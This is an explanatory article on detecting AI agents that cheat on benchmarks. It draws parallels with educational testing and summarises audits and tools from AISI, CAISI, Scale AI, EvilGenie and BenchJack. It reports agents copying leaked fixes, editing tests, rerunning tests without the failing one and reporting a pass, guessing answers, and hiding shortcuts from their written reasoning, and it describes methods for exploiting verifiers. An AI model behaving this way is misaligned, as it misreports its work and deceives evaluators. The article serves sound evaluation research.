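A copied fix and an original one look the same in a table of passes and failures, but a trajectory often shows which one an agent submitted. Educational testers rarely have such a full record. To learn how examinees reach their answers, they time responses, look for unlikely patterns of right and wrong answers, and ask examinees to think aloud. Each of these methods has a rough counterpart for agents.

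### Thinking aloud and written reasoning

In a think-aloud study, examinees report their thoughts as they answer. Kolomitro, MacKenzie and colleagues (2020) studied 92 anatomy students this way in *Problem‐solving strategies used in anatomical multiple‐choice questions*. Ten talked through six questions in interviews, and the other 82 described their reasoning in writing. The researchers identified 16 strategies, many of which involved knowledge of anatomy, such as picturing a structure or recalling a lecture. But one was comparing the language of the options, which is how test-wise examinees find several of the classic cues.

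Thinking aloud can also reveal when an examinee reached a correct answer by faulty reasoning. *Examining response process validity of script concordance testing* describes a study by Power and colleagues, who asked trainee paediatricians to justify their answers to a test of clinical judgement. Some trainees answered correctly despite poor reasoning, the human equivalent of an unearned pass, while others lost marks even though their reasoning was sound.

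The method misses whatever examinees leave out, as Kolomitro and colleagues acknowledge, a weakness it shares with Powers and Wilson's questionnaires about the SAT.

Many models write out their reasoning as they work, which resembles a think-aloud that the evaluator gets without extra work. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, shows why evaluators can't rely on it. The institute used a language model to search trajectories from its cybersecurity tasks for cheating, which it defines as taking a shortcut that is outside the task's scope or against its rules. Every model it tested tried to cheat at least some of the time, and the written reasoning often didn't mention the attempts. Claude Opus 4.7, which decides at each step how much reasoning to write, rarely wrote any about them.

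Asking the models afterwards did not work well either. They did not consistently acknowledge what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. AISI notes that some may have misunderstood what the rules allowed.

A mention of a shortcut in the agent's reasoning is therefore useful evidence, but the lack of one is weak evidence of honest work. Evaluators of agents have one advantage over people who test humans, because the trajectory also records what the agent did. If an agent opens a file of solutions, the command appears in the log whether or not the agent comments on it.

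### Response times and reasoning effort

Testers use response times mainly to detect rapid guessing, which means answering too quickly to have worked on the question. *Comparing Different Approaches of (Not) Accounting for Rapid Guessing* mentions two alternatives: asking examinees how hard they tried and looking for odd answer patterns. Response times have become popular because a computer can collect them without the examinee having to do anything.

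A common rule counts a response as a rapid guess if it takes less than 10% of the average time for that item. In *Changes in the Speed–Ability Relation Through Different Treatments of Rapid Guessing*, this rule gave thresholds of roughly two to five seconds, with a median of three. Testers can check a threshold by comparing the accuracy of responses on either side of it. According to *How Do Test Takers Interact With Simulation-Based Tasks?*, responses slower than the threshold should be correct clearly more often than chance, and faster ones about as often as chance. For tasks that nobody can pass by guessing, testers may set the chance level at zero.

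*Ability Tests Measure Personality, Personality Tests Measure Ability* describes Wise and Kong's index of response-time effort, which is the share of items on which an examinee spent long enough to have tried. Someone who rushes through 6 of 40 items scores 34/40 = 0.85.

For agents, the natural counterpart to response time is the number of steps or tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes) that an attempt uses. A person who guesses rapidly usually gets the item wrong, but an agent that takes a shortcut passes, so an evaluator should look for attempts that are both short and successful.

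*Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) turns this idea into a test called TRACE. The evaluator cuts off a model's reasoning at several points, forces it to answer each time, and estimates the reward each answer would earn. If a model could already earn nearly full reward after a tenth of its reasoning, the rest probably contributed little. In one example, the problem's ID revealed the answer, and the model used it without saying so. TRACE detected such cases better than a monitor that read the reasoning. In *Self-Commitment Latency* (2026), models prompted to use a shortcut similarly settled on an answer earlier and with less uncertainty.

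Both measures suit problems where reasoning leads to a single answer. In agentic tasks, effort is a less reliable sign of a shortcut. A shortcut can save steps, as it did for o3 in Thaman's log-searching task, but finding a leaked fix can take a long search. A strong agent may also repair an easy bug in few steps. Step counts are probably most useful for comparing passes on the same task to choose which trajectories to read.

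### Unlikely patterns of passes

Person-fit statistics measure how well one examinee's pattern of answers matches what a statistical model predicts. A simple version counts Guttman errors, which *A Response-Time-Based Latent Response Mixture Model* defines as pairs of items where someone fails the easier one and passes the harder one. A widely used alternative, l_z, starts from the likelihood of the whole pattern:

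l = Σ [xⱼ ln pⱼ + (1 − xⱼ) ln(1 − pⱼ)]

l_z = (l − expected value of l) / (standard deviation of l)

Here xⱼ is 1 for a pass on item j and 0 for a failure, and pⱼ is the predicted chance of passing. A strongly negative l_z means the pattern is unlikely. In this invented example, two agents each pass three of six tasks, as the model predicts for both.

| Predicted chance of passing | Agent 1 | Agent 2 |
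|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Pass | Pass |
| 0.8 | Pass | Fail |
| 0.7 | Pass | Fail |
| 0.3 | Fail | Fail |
| 0.2 | Fail | Pass |
| 0.1 | Fail | Pass |
| Guttman errors | 0 | 6 |
| l_z | 1.1 | −3.2 |

Agent 2 may have copied the answers to the two hardest tasks, or it may be good at something those tasks require. *Using Person Fit Statistics to Detect Outliers in Survey Research* lists guessing, cheating and a different approach to the questions as possible causes of such patterns, so a low l_z is only a reason to read the trajectories.

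Researchers have tried this method on language models, though not on agentic tasks. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) told models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible, then scored them on HarmBench, which rewards refusing harmful requests. In some runs the instruction applied to every item, and in others only to one category of harm or to items containing a trigger phrase. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of ordinary models, l_z flagged at least 80% of the runs where the instruction applied to only some items, but missed most of the runs where it applied to all of them.

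Person-fit would probably miss an agent that takes shortcuts on every task, because the agent would look more able. It is better suited to an agent that copies only when a task is hard, or to a benchmark where only some of the hard tasks leak.

### What CAISI found in its logs

These indirect methods matter less when an evaluator can read the trajectories. In late 2025, the US centre CAISI published Hamin and Edelman's *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, a review of logs the centre had already collected for other purposes. The review distinguishes solution contamination, in which a model obtains information that improperly reveals the solution, from grader gaming, in which a model exploits a gap in the automated scoring. It defines cheating by whether the behaviour undermines the measurement, regardless of intent.

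In CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale*, three language models read each trajectory alongside a list of known ways to cheat on that benchmark and information about the intended solution. Each model gave each suspected instance of cheating a confidence score from 1 to 10, and CAISI counted detections whose scores averaged at least 5. People then checked every case in which cheating appeared to have produced a pass.

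| Benchmark | What agents did | Where CAISI found it | Share of logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (40 tasks) | Found answers or walkthroughs online | GPT-5 three times, o3 once | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (498 tasks) | Looked up a newer version of the code | o3 on two tasks | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified (498 tasks) | Satisfied the tests without properly fixing the bug | o4-mini on five tasks | 0.2% |
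| CVE-Bench, internal version (15 tasks) | Produced the required effect without using the intended vulnerability | Five models | 4.8% |

CVE-Bench asks agents to attack a server through a specific known vulnerability. On some tasks the goal was to make the server stop responding, and agents did this by flooding it with data instead of using the vulnerability. Several models found loopholes in the same few tasks, which suggests the problem lay more in the tasks than in any one model.

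The percentages are lower bounds because the reviewing models may have missed cases. They are also shares of all attempts, including failures, so they are smaller than the integrity gap. If agents had passed a fifth of their Cybench attempts, for example, 0.3% of attempts would be 1.5% of passes.

Failed attempts to cheat were much more common. All 14 models in one comparison tried to guess a Cybench flag (the secret answer string) on at least one task, and some did so in most of their attempts. They based their guesses on words or clues from the task description and were never correct. This resembles rapid guessing on a task where the chance level is zero. Agents also edited the tests on SWE-bench Verified, but the scoring system restores those files before grading. Such attempts don't affect the score, but they indicate what agents are inclined to try, and a review that covers only passes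 will miss them.

### The Scale AI audit

In September 2026, Luo and colleagues at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and evaluations for AI, published a larger audit. It covered 3,810 passing trajectories from 29 combinations of model and benchmark. Each trajectory went through the following steps:

1. A program scans it for suspicious signs, such as access to the version history, outside websites or files used in grading. If the agent read the history, the program compares what it saw with what it submitted.
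2. A language model judges the pass, using the trajectory, the scan results, the verifier's output and the submission. It does this even if the scan found nothing.
3. A second model argues the opposite case. If the first judge accepted the pass, the second tries to establish a violation without seeing that verdict. If the first judge rejected the pass, the second sees the verdict and the reasons for it, and tests whether the evidence supports them.
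4. If the two judges disagree, another model decides. Disagreements changed 7.9% of cases.

Showing the first verdict to the second judge only when it is an accusation could make the second judge more likely to accept accusations.

The final label is "legitimate", "unearned" or "unearned violation". A pass counts as legitimate unless a judge finds evidence against it. An "unearned violation" must meet the audit's three conditions for reward hacking: mechanism, intent and relevance to the grade.

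One violation involved Core War, a game in which small programs fight each other in a simulator. GPT-5.6 Sol found that a meaningless change to its program altered the simulator's random numbers, so it tried a range of such changes and kept the one with the best results. In another violation, after a test failed, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote that its own code was the cause, reran the tests without that one, and reported that they had passed.

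Other cases show how much the labels depend on judgement. GPT-5.5 had to reproduce an image with a similarity of at least 0.99 and had reached 0.988. It then added a correction for parts of a single row, which raised the similarity to 0.994. The judges called this pass unearned but found too little evidence to call it a violation, although the correction looks about as deliberate as the changes in the Core War case.

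The unearned label also covers passes that may have been earned honestly. One of its categories is for agents that edited files well outside the task's scope, which by the category's own definition doesn't establish an unearned pass. Another is for attempts to game the grading that had no effect. The integrity gap in this audit may therefore be too large for some models.

The next table shows the results for SWE-bench Pro, counting only tasks on which the audit compared models from the same developer.

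| Model | Tasks compared | Violations | 95% interval | Integrity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 | 24% | 15–38% | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 49 | 73% | 60–84% | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 | 11% | 4–25% | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 Codex | 104 | 2% | 1–7% | 30% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 68% | 59–76% | 70% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0% | 0–4% | 4% |

Both developers' rates rose sharply and then fell. The 73% for Fable 5 is similar to the 63% of passes that Cursor attributed to copying in its audit of Opus 4.8 Max on the same benchmark.

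Luo and colleagues warn that the table does not isolate changes in the models' behaviour, because access to the version history and the internet was not equal. Most of the recent fall came from fewer agents copying from the version history, a shortcut that depends directly on that access. Across the benchmarks, these violations fell from 84 for GPT-5.6 Sol to 1 for GPT-6 Astra.

Opus 4.7 also had three attempts at each task, while Fable 5 had one, and a task counted as a violation if any passing attempt contained one. This should have raised the violation rate for Opus 4.7, so the true increase from Opus 4.7 to Fable 5 may be larger than the table shows.

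Fable 5's rate was still 67% on the 36 tasks that Fable 5.1 passed, so the smaller set of tasks does not explain most of the fall from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1. The OpenAI sample is harder to interpret because GPT-5.1 Codex and GPT-5.6 Sol each passed all 104 tasks. That is surprising on a difficult benchmark and may mean the sample favoured tasks those models had already passed.

The violation rates on SWE-bench Pro were also unusual. On MCP Atlas, where agents call outside services to answer questions, no model's violation rate exceeded 4%. Rates therefore varied as much between benchmarks as between models, so a single cheating rate for a model would mean little.

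### Why 87% agreement gives a kappa of 0.25

To check the judges, two of the researchers independently labelled 39 trajectories as legitimate or unearned. They agreed on 34, or 87.2%, which sounds reassuring. But Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, was only 0.25. Kappa subtracts the agreement that two people would reach by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected if each person assigned labels at random while keeping their own overall proportions. Luo and colleagues do not give the full table of labels, but their figures are enough to reconstruct it because the same researcher gave the harsher label in every disagreement.

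| | Harsher researcher: legitimate | Harsher researcher: unearned | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milder researcher: legitimate | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Milder researcher: unearned | 0 | 33 | 33 |
| Total | 1 | 38 | 39 |

The chance agreement is (6/39 × 1/39) + (33/39 × 38/39) = 0.83. Kappa is therefore (0.872 − 0.828)/(1 − 0.828) = 0.25.

Swapping the two labels would give the same kappa, with 33 cases that both researchers called legitimate and one that both called unearned. But the researchers also recorded whether each unearned pass was a violation, and with that distinction they agreed on 31 cases instead of 34. They must therefore have disagreed about violations in three cases that both called unearned, which rules out the swapped counts.

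Kappa is low mainly because nearly all the cases were unearned. If the researchers had agreed on 17 legitimate and 17 unearned passes and disagreed on the same five, agreement would still be 87.2%, but agreement expected by chance would be 0.49 and kappa would be 0.75. Luo and colleagues report an adjusted kappa of 0.74, which treats the two labels as equally common.

The adjustment corrects for the imbalance but not for the shortage of legitimate cases. Of the six passes that at least one researcher called legitimate, the two agreed on only one. The sample therefore gives good evidence that they recognise the same unearned passes, but almost no evidence that they recognise the same legitimate ones.

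The automated judges matched the researchers on all 31 cases where the researchers all agreed with each other. Only one of those was a legitimate pass, so the result is almost no evidence of how often the judges reject legitimate passes. A judge that rejected every pass could have matched on the other 30. Leaving out the disputed cases also made the test easier.

That error rate matters because most passes in the full audit were probably legitimate. The judges flagged 313 of about 3,400 passed tasks. If they caught every illegitimate pass but also wrongly flagged 5% of the legitimate ones, about 160 of those flags, roughly half, would be false.

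A 5% error rate could account for nearly all the violations on MCP Atlas, but hardly for a rate of 68% or 73% on SWE-bench Pro. Many of the SWE-bench Pro cases also have stronger evidence, because the log records the agent opening the published fix and the submission closely matches it. The high rates and the large changes between models are therefore much more trustworthy than the small differences elsewhere. A sample with equal numbers of accepted and rejected passes would have tested the judges better.

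### Lucky passes

*AgentLens* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) examines the quality of the work that led to a pass. It uses runs from eight models on SWE-bench Verified and scores the 1,136 passing runs on 47 tasks.

The program first labels each action as exploring, implementing, verifying or organising. It then merges several passing runs of the same task into a map of known routes to a solution, leaving out the run it is about to score. It scores each run out of 100, giving higher scores to runs that cover one of these routes and move steadily from exploring to implementing to verifying. A pass that scores below 47 is labelled a lucky pass. This label went to 122 runs, or 10.7%, with rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 23.2% for GPT-4.1.

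| Type of lucky pass | Number |
|---|---|
| Repeated attempts until one worked | 42 |
| Partial fix that the tests did not catch | 41 |
| Short run with no verification | 19 |
| Valid but unusual approach | 15 |
| Long, unfocused exploration | 5 |

Most of these passes are not clearly unearned. The partial fixes, which make up 3.6% of all passes, fit the definition best. An agent that finds a correct fix by trial and error has worked inefficiently but may still have shown the skill. The 15 valid but unusual solutions should not count against an agent, and excluding them would lower the lucky rate to 9.4%.

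The cutoff of 47 is also somewhat arbitrary. Sahoo and colleagues chose it because it best separated passing runs from failing ones in a pilot study, and they had calculated it for a slightly different score. Human reviewers found that the labels for individual actions were 94% accurate, but the cutoff is not based on human judgements about which passes were lucky.

The method could also miss the most serious shortcuts. An agent that finds a leaked fix, applies it and runs the tests has explored, implemented and verified in the right order. If most passing runs of a task copied the fix, copying would become one of the known routes, and a run that solved the task without copying might score lower because it differed. The item-rest correlation has a similar weakness, because it also uses the other results as a standard.

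### How well automated detectors work

*EvilGenie* compares three ways to detect reward hacking. Agents attempted 154 hard programming problems in a folder containing some of the tests, which they could read and edit. The researchers withheld the other tests, recorded any changes to the test files, and asked language models to judge the final code. People then reviewed the suspicious cases.

Hidden tests were wrong in both directions. Of 14 submissions that passed the visible tests and failed a hidden one, seven were reward hacking and four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case. The other three used heuristics, rules that work on many inputs but don't solve the problem in general. In three more cases, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a heuristic that also passed the hidden tests.

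Watching for edited files produced a different kind of false alarm. Gemini deleted the test script several times, but only after solving the problem, apparently to tidy up.

The language models did best. As a judge, GPT-5 gave three false positives and missed two of the 12 confirmed cases of reward hacking, a miss rate of 16.7%. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 45%. It could be even higher, because the researchers did not check every submission that the detectors accepted. Nearly all of GPT-5's errors involved problems with faulty or overly strict tests, where people might also disagree about what counts as reward hacking.

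These problems are small, so the results may not carry over to longer tasks. *EvilGenie* reports that METR found a similar miss rate on its more complex tasks but a higher rate of false accusations (4.6% compared with 1%). It also notes that the judges in ImpossibleBench did much worse on SWE-bench than on short programming problems.

The judges in *EvilGenie* also saw only the problem and the final code. That is enough to spot a program that recognises particular test inputs, but a correct solution copied from elsewhere would look the same as an original one. Judges need the trajectory to detect copying, and trajectories are long. CAISI recommends automated review partly because people who check only a few logs are likely to miss rare behaviour.

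### Memory and motives

Even a judge that reads the whole trajectory without error may miss a solution that the agent remembers from training, because the recorded actions can look the same as honest work. The judge can detect recall mainly when the agent knows something it could not have derived, such as the unspecified parameter that GPT-5.2 recalled from release notes. Luo and colleagues include unexpected knowledge among the signs of an unearned pass but do not treat it as sufficient for a violation. Cutting the reasoning short, as TRACE does, might reveal that an answer was available from the start, but this would also be true of an easy problem.

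Motives are difficult to establish for a similar reason. The best evidence comes from cases like those AISI describes, in which a model considers whether an action would be cheating and then goes ahead. But this evidence is available only if the model writes down its reasoning and the evaluator can read it. AISI excluded GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 from its analysis of reasoning because it lacked full access to theirs.

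This could distort comparisons of violation rates. Two agents might take the same shortcut for the same reason, but a judge could establish intent more easily for the one that explained its reasoning, and the other might receive the milder label of unearned. On SWE-bench Pro, GPT-5.1 Codex had 2 violations and 29 other unearned passes, while GPT-5.6 Sol had 71 violations and 2 other unearned passes. Some of that difference could come from how openly each model reasoned, although the audit did not test this. The integrity gap is less affected because it counts unearned passes regardless of motive.

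## Reviewing tasks before release and repairing them afterwards

A trajectory audit finds an unearned pass only after an agent has received credit for it. Educational testers try to catch a flawed item before it counts towards anyone's grade. Item writers follow written guidelines, a panel reviews their work, and a group of examinees tries the items out. The testers then keep, revise or discard each item. Benchmark designers have begun to develop a similar process and have added a step in which an agent tries to exploit flaws in the task.

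### How testers review items

Haladyna, Downing and Rodriguez (2002), in *A Review of Multiple-Choice Item-Writing Guidelines for Classroom Assessment*, compiled 31 guidelines and checked them against 27 textbooks and 27 research studies and reviews. One guideline is to avoid giving clues to the right answer. The examples of such clues in the online notes *Haladyna (2002)*, such as absolute terms and grammatical mismatches, are largely those Gibb tested in 1964. Other guidelines are to make every distractor plausible and to base distractors on students' typical errors.

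Medical schools have their own standard guide, a manual by Case and Swanson that the US National Board of Medical Examiners uses for its exams. Karthikeyan, O'Connor and Hu (2019), in *Barriers and facilitators to writing quality items for medical school assessments*, call it perhaps the best recognised guide in medical education.

*Development of a shared item repository for progress testing in veterinary education* (Schaper, van Haeften et al., 2023) describes how six European veterinary schools used the whole routine to build a shared bank of questions. Teachers wrote the questions from guidelines and templates. Colleagues at the same school checked each question, and two or three students commented on it. The project's office then looked for technical and language errors, and a committee of senior teachers from all six schools checked the content. Finally, students took the questions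 that had passed review in trial tests, with a target of about 300 responses per test, and the committee considered the statistics.

| Stage | Questions remaining |
|---|---|
| Submitted after review at the local school | 1,836 |
| After the central check for technical flaws and repetition | 1,342 |
| After review by the committee | 961 |
| After the trial with students | 821 |

Reviewers rejected 875 questions by reading them, although many were duplicates or outside the syllabus rather than flawed. The trial removed another 140, about 15% of the questions that had survived every earlier check. In one of these, stronger students were more likely to choose a particular distractor, as with the item about Jupiter. The committee revised and retested a few items but then discarded most of those, which suggests that flawed items are harder to repair than to find.

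### Whether review and training reduce flaws

The evidence is encouraging but mostly weak. *Identification of technical item flaws leads to improvement of the quality* reports that the share of flawed items in one set of exams fell from 67% in 2009 to 36% in 2010 and 21% in 2011, while a committee identified the flaws. The study had no comparison group, so other changes could have contributed.

Karthikeyan and colleagues found 13 relevant studies from medical schools. Eight tested an intervention, usually by comparing items that one group of teachers wrote before and after it. In some, the teachers had volunteered for training and were probably keener than most. In one of the better studies, raters who did not know which year each exam came from gave higher scores to the exams written after the school introduced guidelines and a review committee.

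In another study, raters scored 555 items from three medical schools and gave higher scores to those by writers the National Board had trained. The raters had the same training, so they may have been rewarding familiar habits. Karthikeyan and colleagues do not count this as a flaw, because they define a good item as one that follows the guidelines. That definition leaves open whether such items measure the target skill better.

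Guidelines alone do not prevent flaws. In a study by Downing, one in three items on a basic science test had flaws even though guidelines were available. Short training also seems insufficient. *Efficacy of Faculty Development Training Workshops (FDTWs) on Writing High-Quality Multiple-Choice Questions* concludes that a one-day workshop cannot achieve its aim by itself. *Effectiveness of longitudinal faculty development programs on MCQs items writing skills* followed repeated training over several years and found fewer flaws and more distractors that examinees chose.

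Review panels notice the classic cues. In *Exploring the experiences of content experts with item vetting*, panel members commonly found convergence and items whose longest option was correct. It is less clear how much review reduces the advantage of test-wise examinees, because most of these studies count flaws or measure item discrimination, which a cue can leave almost unchanged.

### Two checklists for agentic tasks

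Zhu and colleagues wrote the Agentic Benchmark Checklist after studying 17 widely used benchmarks. It has ten checks on task validity, which cover the tools, environment and setup. Another 20 checks, on outcome validity, depend on how the verifier works. A third part covers what designers should report when they cannot remove a flaw. They applied the checklist to ten benchmarks and found that seven had problems with task validity, seven with outcome validity, and all ten with reporting.

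Zhu and colleagues report that applying the checklist to CVE-Bench, in which agents attack web applications with known vulnerabilities, reduced the overestimate of agents' performance by 33 percentage points. One flaw had inflated results by 32.5 points. The verifier was supposed to detect an attack that works by delaying the database, but it only searched the log for a delay command and did not check that the database had run it. The team found a second flaw during trial runs, when agents kept passing one type of attack suspiciously easily. The agents could directly reach a server that they were supposed to reach only through the application under attack.

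The second checklist comes from Wang and colleagues, who turned BenchJack's eight flaw classes into 30 questions. The next table pairs some checks from both lists with practices in educational testing. The pairings are inferences, since neither checklist cites the item-writing guidelines as its model.

| Practice in testing | Agentic Benchmark Checklist | BenchJack's checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid clues to the answer | Isolate agents from the reference answers | Keep reference answers out of the agent's files |
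| Make every distractor plausible | Make answers too complex to guess | Run a do-nothing agent on every task |
| Base distractors on typical errors | Test edge cases | Test the scorer on answers it should reject |
| Have a panel review each item | Verify the reference answers and tests | Review the scoring code from an attacker's viewpoint |
| Try items out on examinees | Investigate odd results in pilot runs | Attack the whole evaluation before release |
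| None | Check that the agent changed nothing else | Run the verifier outside the agent's environment |

The last row covers much of BenchJack's list, though it is only one line. Half of the 30 questions concern isolation, the handling of agents' input, and permissions. Of those 15, only the one about keeping reference answers away from the agent has a clear counterpart in item writing. The five questions about models used as judges resemble instructions for essay markers more than rules for writing multiple-choice items.

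Reviewing against a checklist carries over well from exams to benchmarks. It makes reviewers look for the same known problems every time, which benchmark designers need at least as much as exam writers do. But Downing's result suggests that designers may have a checklist and still release flawed tasks, and no study has yet compared benchmarks built with and without one.

### Checking the parts of a task against one another

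People who write a task find it hard to notice what they left out of the instructions, because they already know what they meant. Exam boards use panels partly for this reason. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents BenchGuard, a tool that uses a language model to compare a task's instructions, reference solution, scoring script and environment, and report any inconsistencies for an expert to check.

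BenchGuard found 12 defects in ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks, and the benchmark's developers confirmed all of them. Nine subject experts had already helped validate these tasks. In one task, the instructions required a list of drugs in chemical notation, but the scoring script searched for a drug's ordinary name.

The second test used 50 bioinformatics tasks that experts had independently reviewed. The experts had corrected 17 of them, and Tu and colleagues divided the corrections into 24 issues. The best single model identified 13 of these (54%), and five models together identified 20 (83%), at a total cost of under $15. The models also found that one reference solution removed two samples from the data, a step that the instructions never mentioned and the experts had missed. But the five models produced 383 findings, including repeats, so people still had to sort real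 defects from false alarms and trivial points.

Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, applied a similar tool to 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks and reported major problems in 25.7% of them. When they tested the tool on Terminal-Bench 2, it found 14 of the 21 problems that the maintainers had independently fixed. They also checked by hand 11 of the problems it reported in other tasks, and eight were clearly right. The 25.7% therefore probably includes a fair number of false alarms, although the tool also misses real problems.

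These audits mainly catch tasks that are unfair to honest agents. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues define a major problem as one that makes a task unsolvable. Removing the affected tasks raised average scores on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2 by almost 10%. A task's instructions, tests and reference solution can all be consistent with each other even when the solution is left where an agent can find it.

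### Telling an agent to pass without doing the task

In adversarial review, the reviewer looks for shortcuts directly by telling an agent to pass by any means except doing the task, then examining how it succeeded. Item writing has no real equivalent, though Gibb's test of cue use comes close.

BenchJack first maps how the benchmark runs and where the agent's output reaches the scoring program. Then it searches for the eight classes of flaw. Finally, it writes an exploit and runs it through the benchmark's official scoring process. The exploit may use only information and actions available to an ordinary agent during the evaluation. Wang and colleagues found 219 separate flaws in ten benchmarks, and BenchJack achieved near-perfect scores on nine of the benchmarks without solving any tasks. On the tenth, AgentBench, the exploit worked on only some tasks because they are so varied.

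In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) told three frontier models to pass 1,968 command-line tasks without solving them. The models saw only the task description and the working environment, not the verifier's code. They succeeded on 323 tasks (16%). A judging model discarded a quarter of all passes because they looked like honest solutions.

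The share of tasks found to be exploitable depends heavily on the attacker. Zhong's team found that agents could exploit 13 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. The similar audit that reported exploits in 22% of command-line tasks found them in 47 of the 89. Neither audit showed the models the verifier's code. BenchJack, which could read the code and look for a weakness in the shared grading setup, exploited nearly all 89. A figure such as 16% therefore measures what particular attackers achieved with particular information, and a low figure doesn't show that the remaining tasks are safe.

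### The hacker-fixer loop

Finding an exploit is more useful if someone then removes the flaw. Zhong and colleagues automated both steps with three agents:

1. A hacker tries up to three times to pass the verifier without solving the task. If it fails every time, the loop stops.
2. A fixer studies the successful exploit and changes the verifier to reject it.
3. A solver attempts the task honestly. If the new verifier accepts its solution, the change stays. If not, the loop undoes the change and tells the fixer what went wrong.

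The researchers also gave the hacker access to the verifier's code, which ordinary agents would not have, and let fixers share repairs between tasks that used the same grading software. They ran the hacker and fixer on a relatively weak model, Gemini 3 Flash, and tested the results with the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro.

| Attempts by Gemini 3.1 Pro | Original verifier | Repaired verifier |
|---|---|---|
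| KernelBench: attacks based on published exploits | 62% | 0% |
| KernelBench: attacks without hints | 76% | 0% |
| KernelBench: honest attempts accepted | 98% | 98% |
| Terminal-Bench: attacks based on published exploits | 50% | 39% |
| Terminal-Bench: attacks without hints | 39% | 17% |
| Terminal-Bench: honest attempts accepted | 76% | 65% |

KernelBench asks agents to write fast programs for graphics chips. Its tasks all use the same verifier, so a repair to one task helps with all the others. One flaw in the verifier was that it timed each program with a clock the program could alter. The final verifier for the task the researchers evaluated contained repairs from 13 other tasks and none from its own. Terminal-Bench's tasks have much less in common, which probably explains some of the difference in results.

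The table's zeros for KernelBench were measured after the researchers had a model relax two of the defences. The verifier that came out of the loop stopped every attack but also rejected every honest attempt. To save time, the researchers had used the reference solution in place of an honest solver. The reference solution never called a standard function that the instructions recommend to agents, so the loop did not detect that the fixer had blocked that function. Relaxing the two defences restored honest passes without letting any attacks through.

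Terminal-Bench used an honest solver, but acceptance of honest attempts still fell by 11 percentage points. A single check will often miss this kind of damage. If a repair wrongly rejects 10% of good solutions, a good solution will still pass 90% of the time. In one task, the fixer added a test that compared the agent's calculations with a reference. The test stopped agents from faking the result but also rejected some legitimate ways of improving the program.

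Some tasks have flaws that no change to the verifier can fix. One Terminal-Bench task asks the agent to overwrite a file several times before deleting it, so that nobody can recover the data. The verifier has no access to the underlying disk, so it cannot distinguish this from an ordinary deletion. The designer would have to change the environment or drop the task.

### When a patch leaves the design flaw in place

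Wang and colleagues also patched the benchmarks that BenchJack had attacked. When they reran the original exploits, the success rate fell almost to zero. But when they let BenchJack look for new exploits, the share of exploitable tasks fell by more than half on only four benchmarks, and SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench remained highly exploitable.

They attribute the difference to isolation. If the agent and the verifier share an environment, a patch usually adds another check in a place the agent can still alter. Moving the verifier somewhere the agent can't alter would be safer, but it means rebuilding part of the benchmark.

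Repair worked well on four benchmarks, AgentBench, WebArena, SWE-bench Pro and OSWorld (a benchmark of desktop computer tasks). After up to three rounds of attack and repair, fewer than 10% of tasks on each were exploitable, and none were on WebArena or OSWorld. Isolation may not fully explain this, because BenchJack had listed poor isolation as one of SWE-bench Pro's main flaws. These figures also count only exploitable tasks. The KernelBench result shows that a benchmark can reach zero by rejecting honest work, so designers also need to know how often that happens.

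### Three repairs by Luo and colleagues

Luo and colleagues followed three tasks from their audit through repair and re-evaluation. They distinguish closing a route, where the recorded exploit no longer works, from closing a channel, where no new attempt reaches the protected information by any route.

In the first case, an agent had copied a fix from the version history of Ansible, a tool for managing computers. The task's configuration file also named the commit containing the fix, but the software running the task ignored that field, so editing it would have had no effect. The repair had to remove the fix from the environment the agent used. Researchers and an automated tool each produced a working repair, and in fresh attempts agents solved the task without shortcuts.

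The second repair made a task much harder. Agents had to describe an industrial robot's joints and parts from 3D files, but three models instead found an existing description online. Each used a different source, so blocking individual websites would not have been enough, and the repair cut off the network entirely. Each model then had three new attempts, and only one of the nine passed, by Claude Fable 5. In that attempt, Fable 5 could not install a standard library for reading 3D files and had to write its own software. Cutting off the network had removed a legitimate tool along with the shortcut, so some of the added difficulty may be unrelated to the target skill.

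The third case shows most clearly why replaying an exploit isn't enough to verify a repair. The repair stopped agents from reading a protected file through the version history, and the recorded exploit failed when replayed. But another copy of the file remained in the environment, and the agent read it in one of seven fresh attempts. After the team removed that copy, no agent reached the protected content in further attempts, and one passed honestly.

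More clean attempts give more reassurance. If agents had the same one-in-seven chance of finding a remaining copy on each attempt, eight independent attempts would all miss it (6/7)⁸ = 29% of the time. Bringing that below 5% would take 20 attempts. Luo and colleagues therefore describe channel closure as a result for the agents and number of attempts tested, not as proof.

They also require evidence that an agent can still pass the repaired task without a shortcut. A passing reference solution shows only that the verifier accepts one known answer. If a repair stops the exploit but no new attempt succeeds, they record the task as sealed but not yet ready for reuse. The veterinary schools likewise tried revised items on students again before adding them to the question bank.

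### How long a review lasts

A reviewed exam question usually stays sound, but it can become unusable, as the question about Jupiter did when the facts changed. Karthikeyan and colleagues describe a medical school in Pakistan that had to write new questions quickly after someone hacked its question bank. Agentic tasks become unusable for the same reasons. On OSWorld, changes to public websites broke 13 of 46 browser tasks, which Zhu and colleagues estimate lowered one leading agent's score on that section by 28 percentage points.

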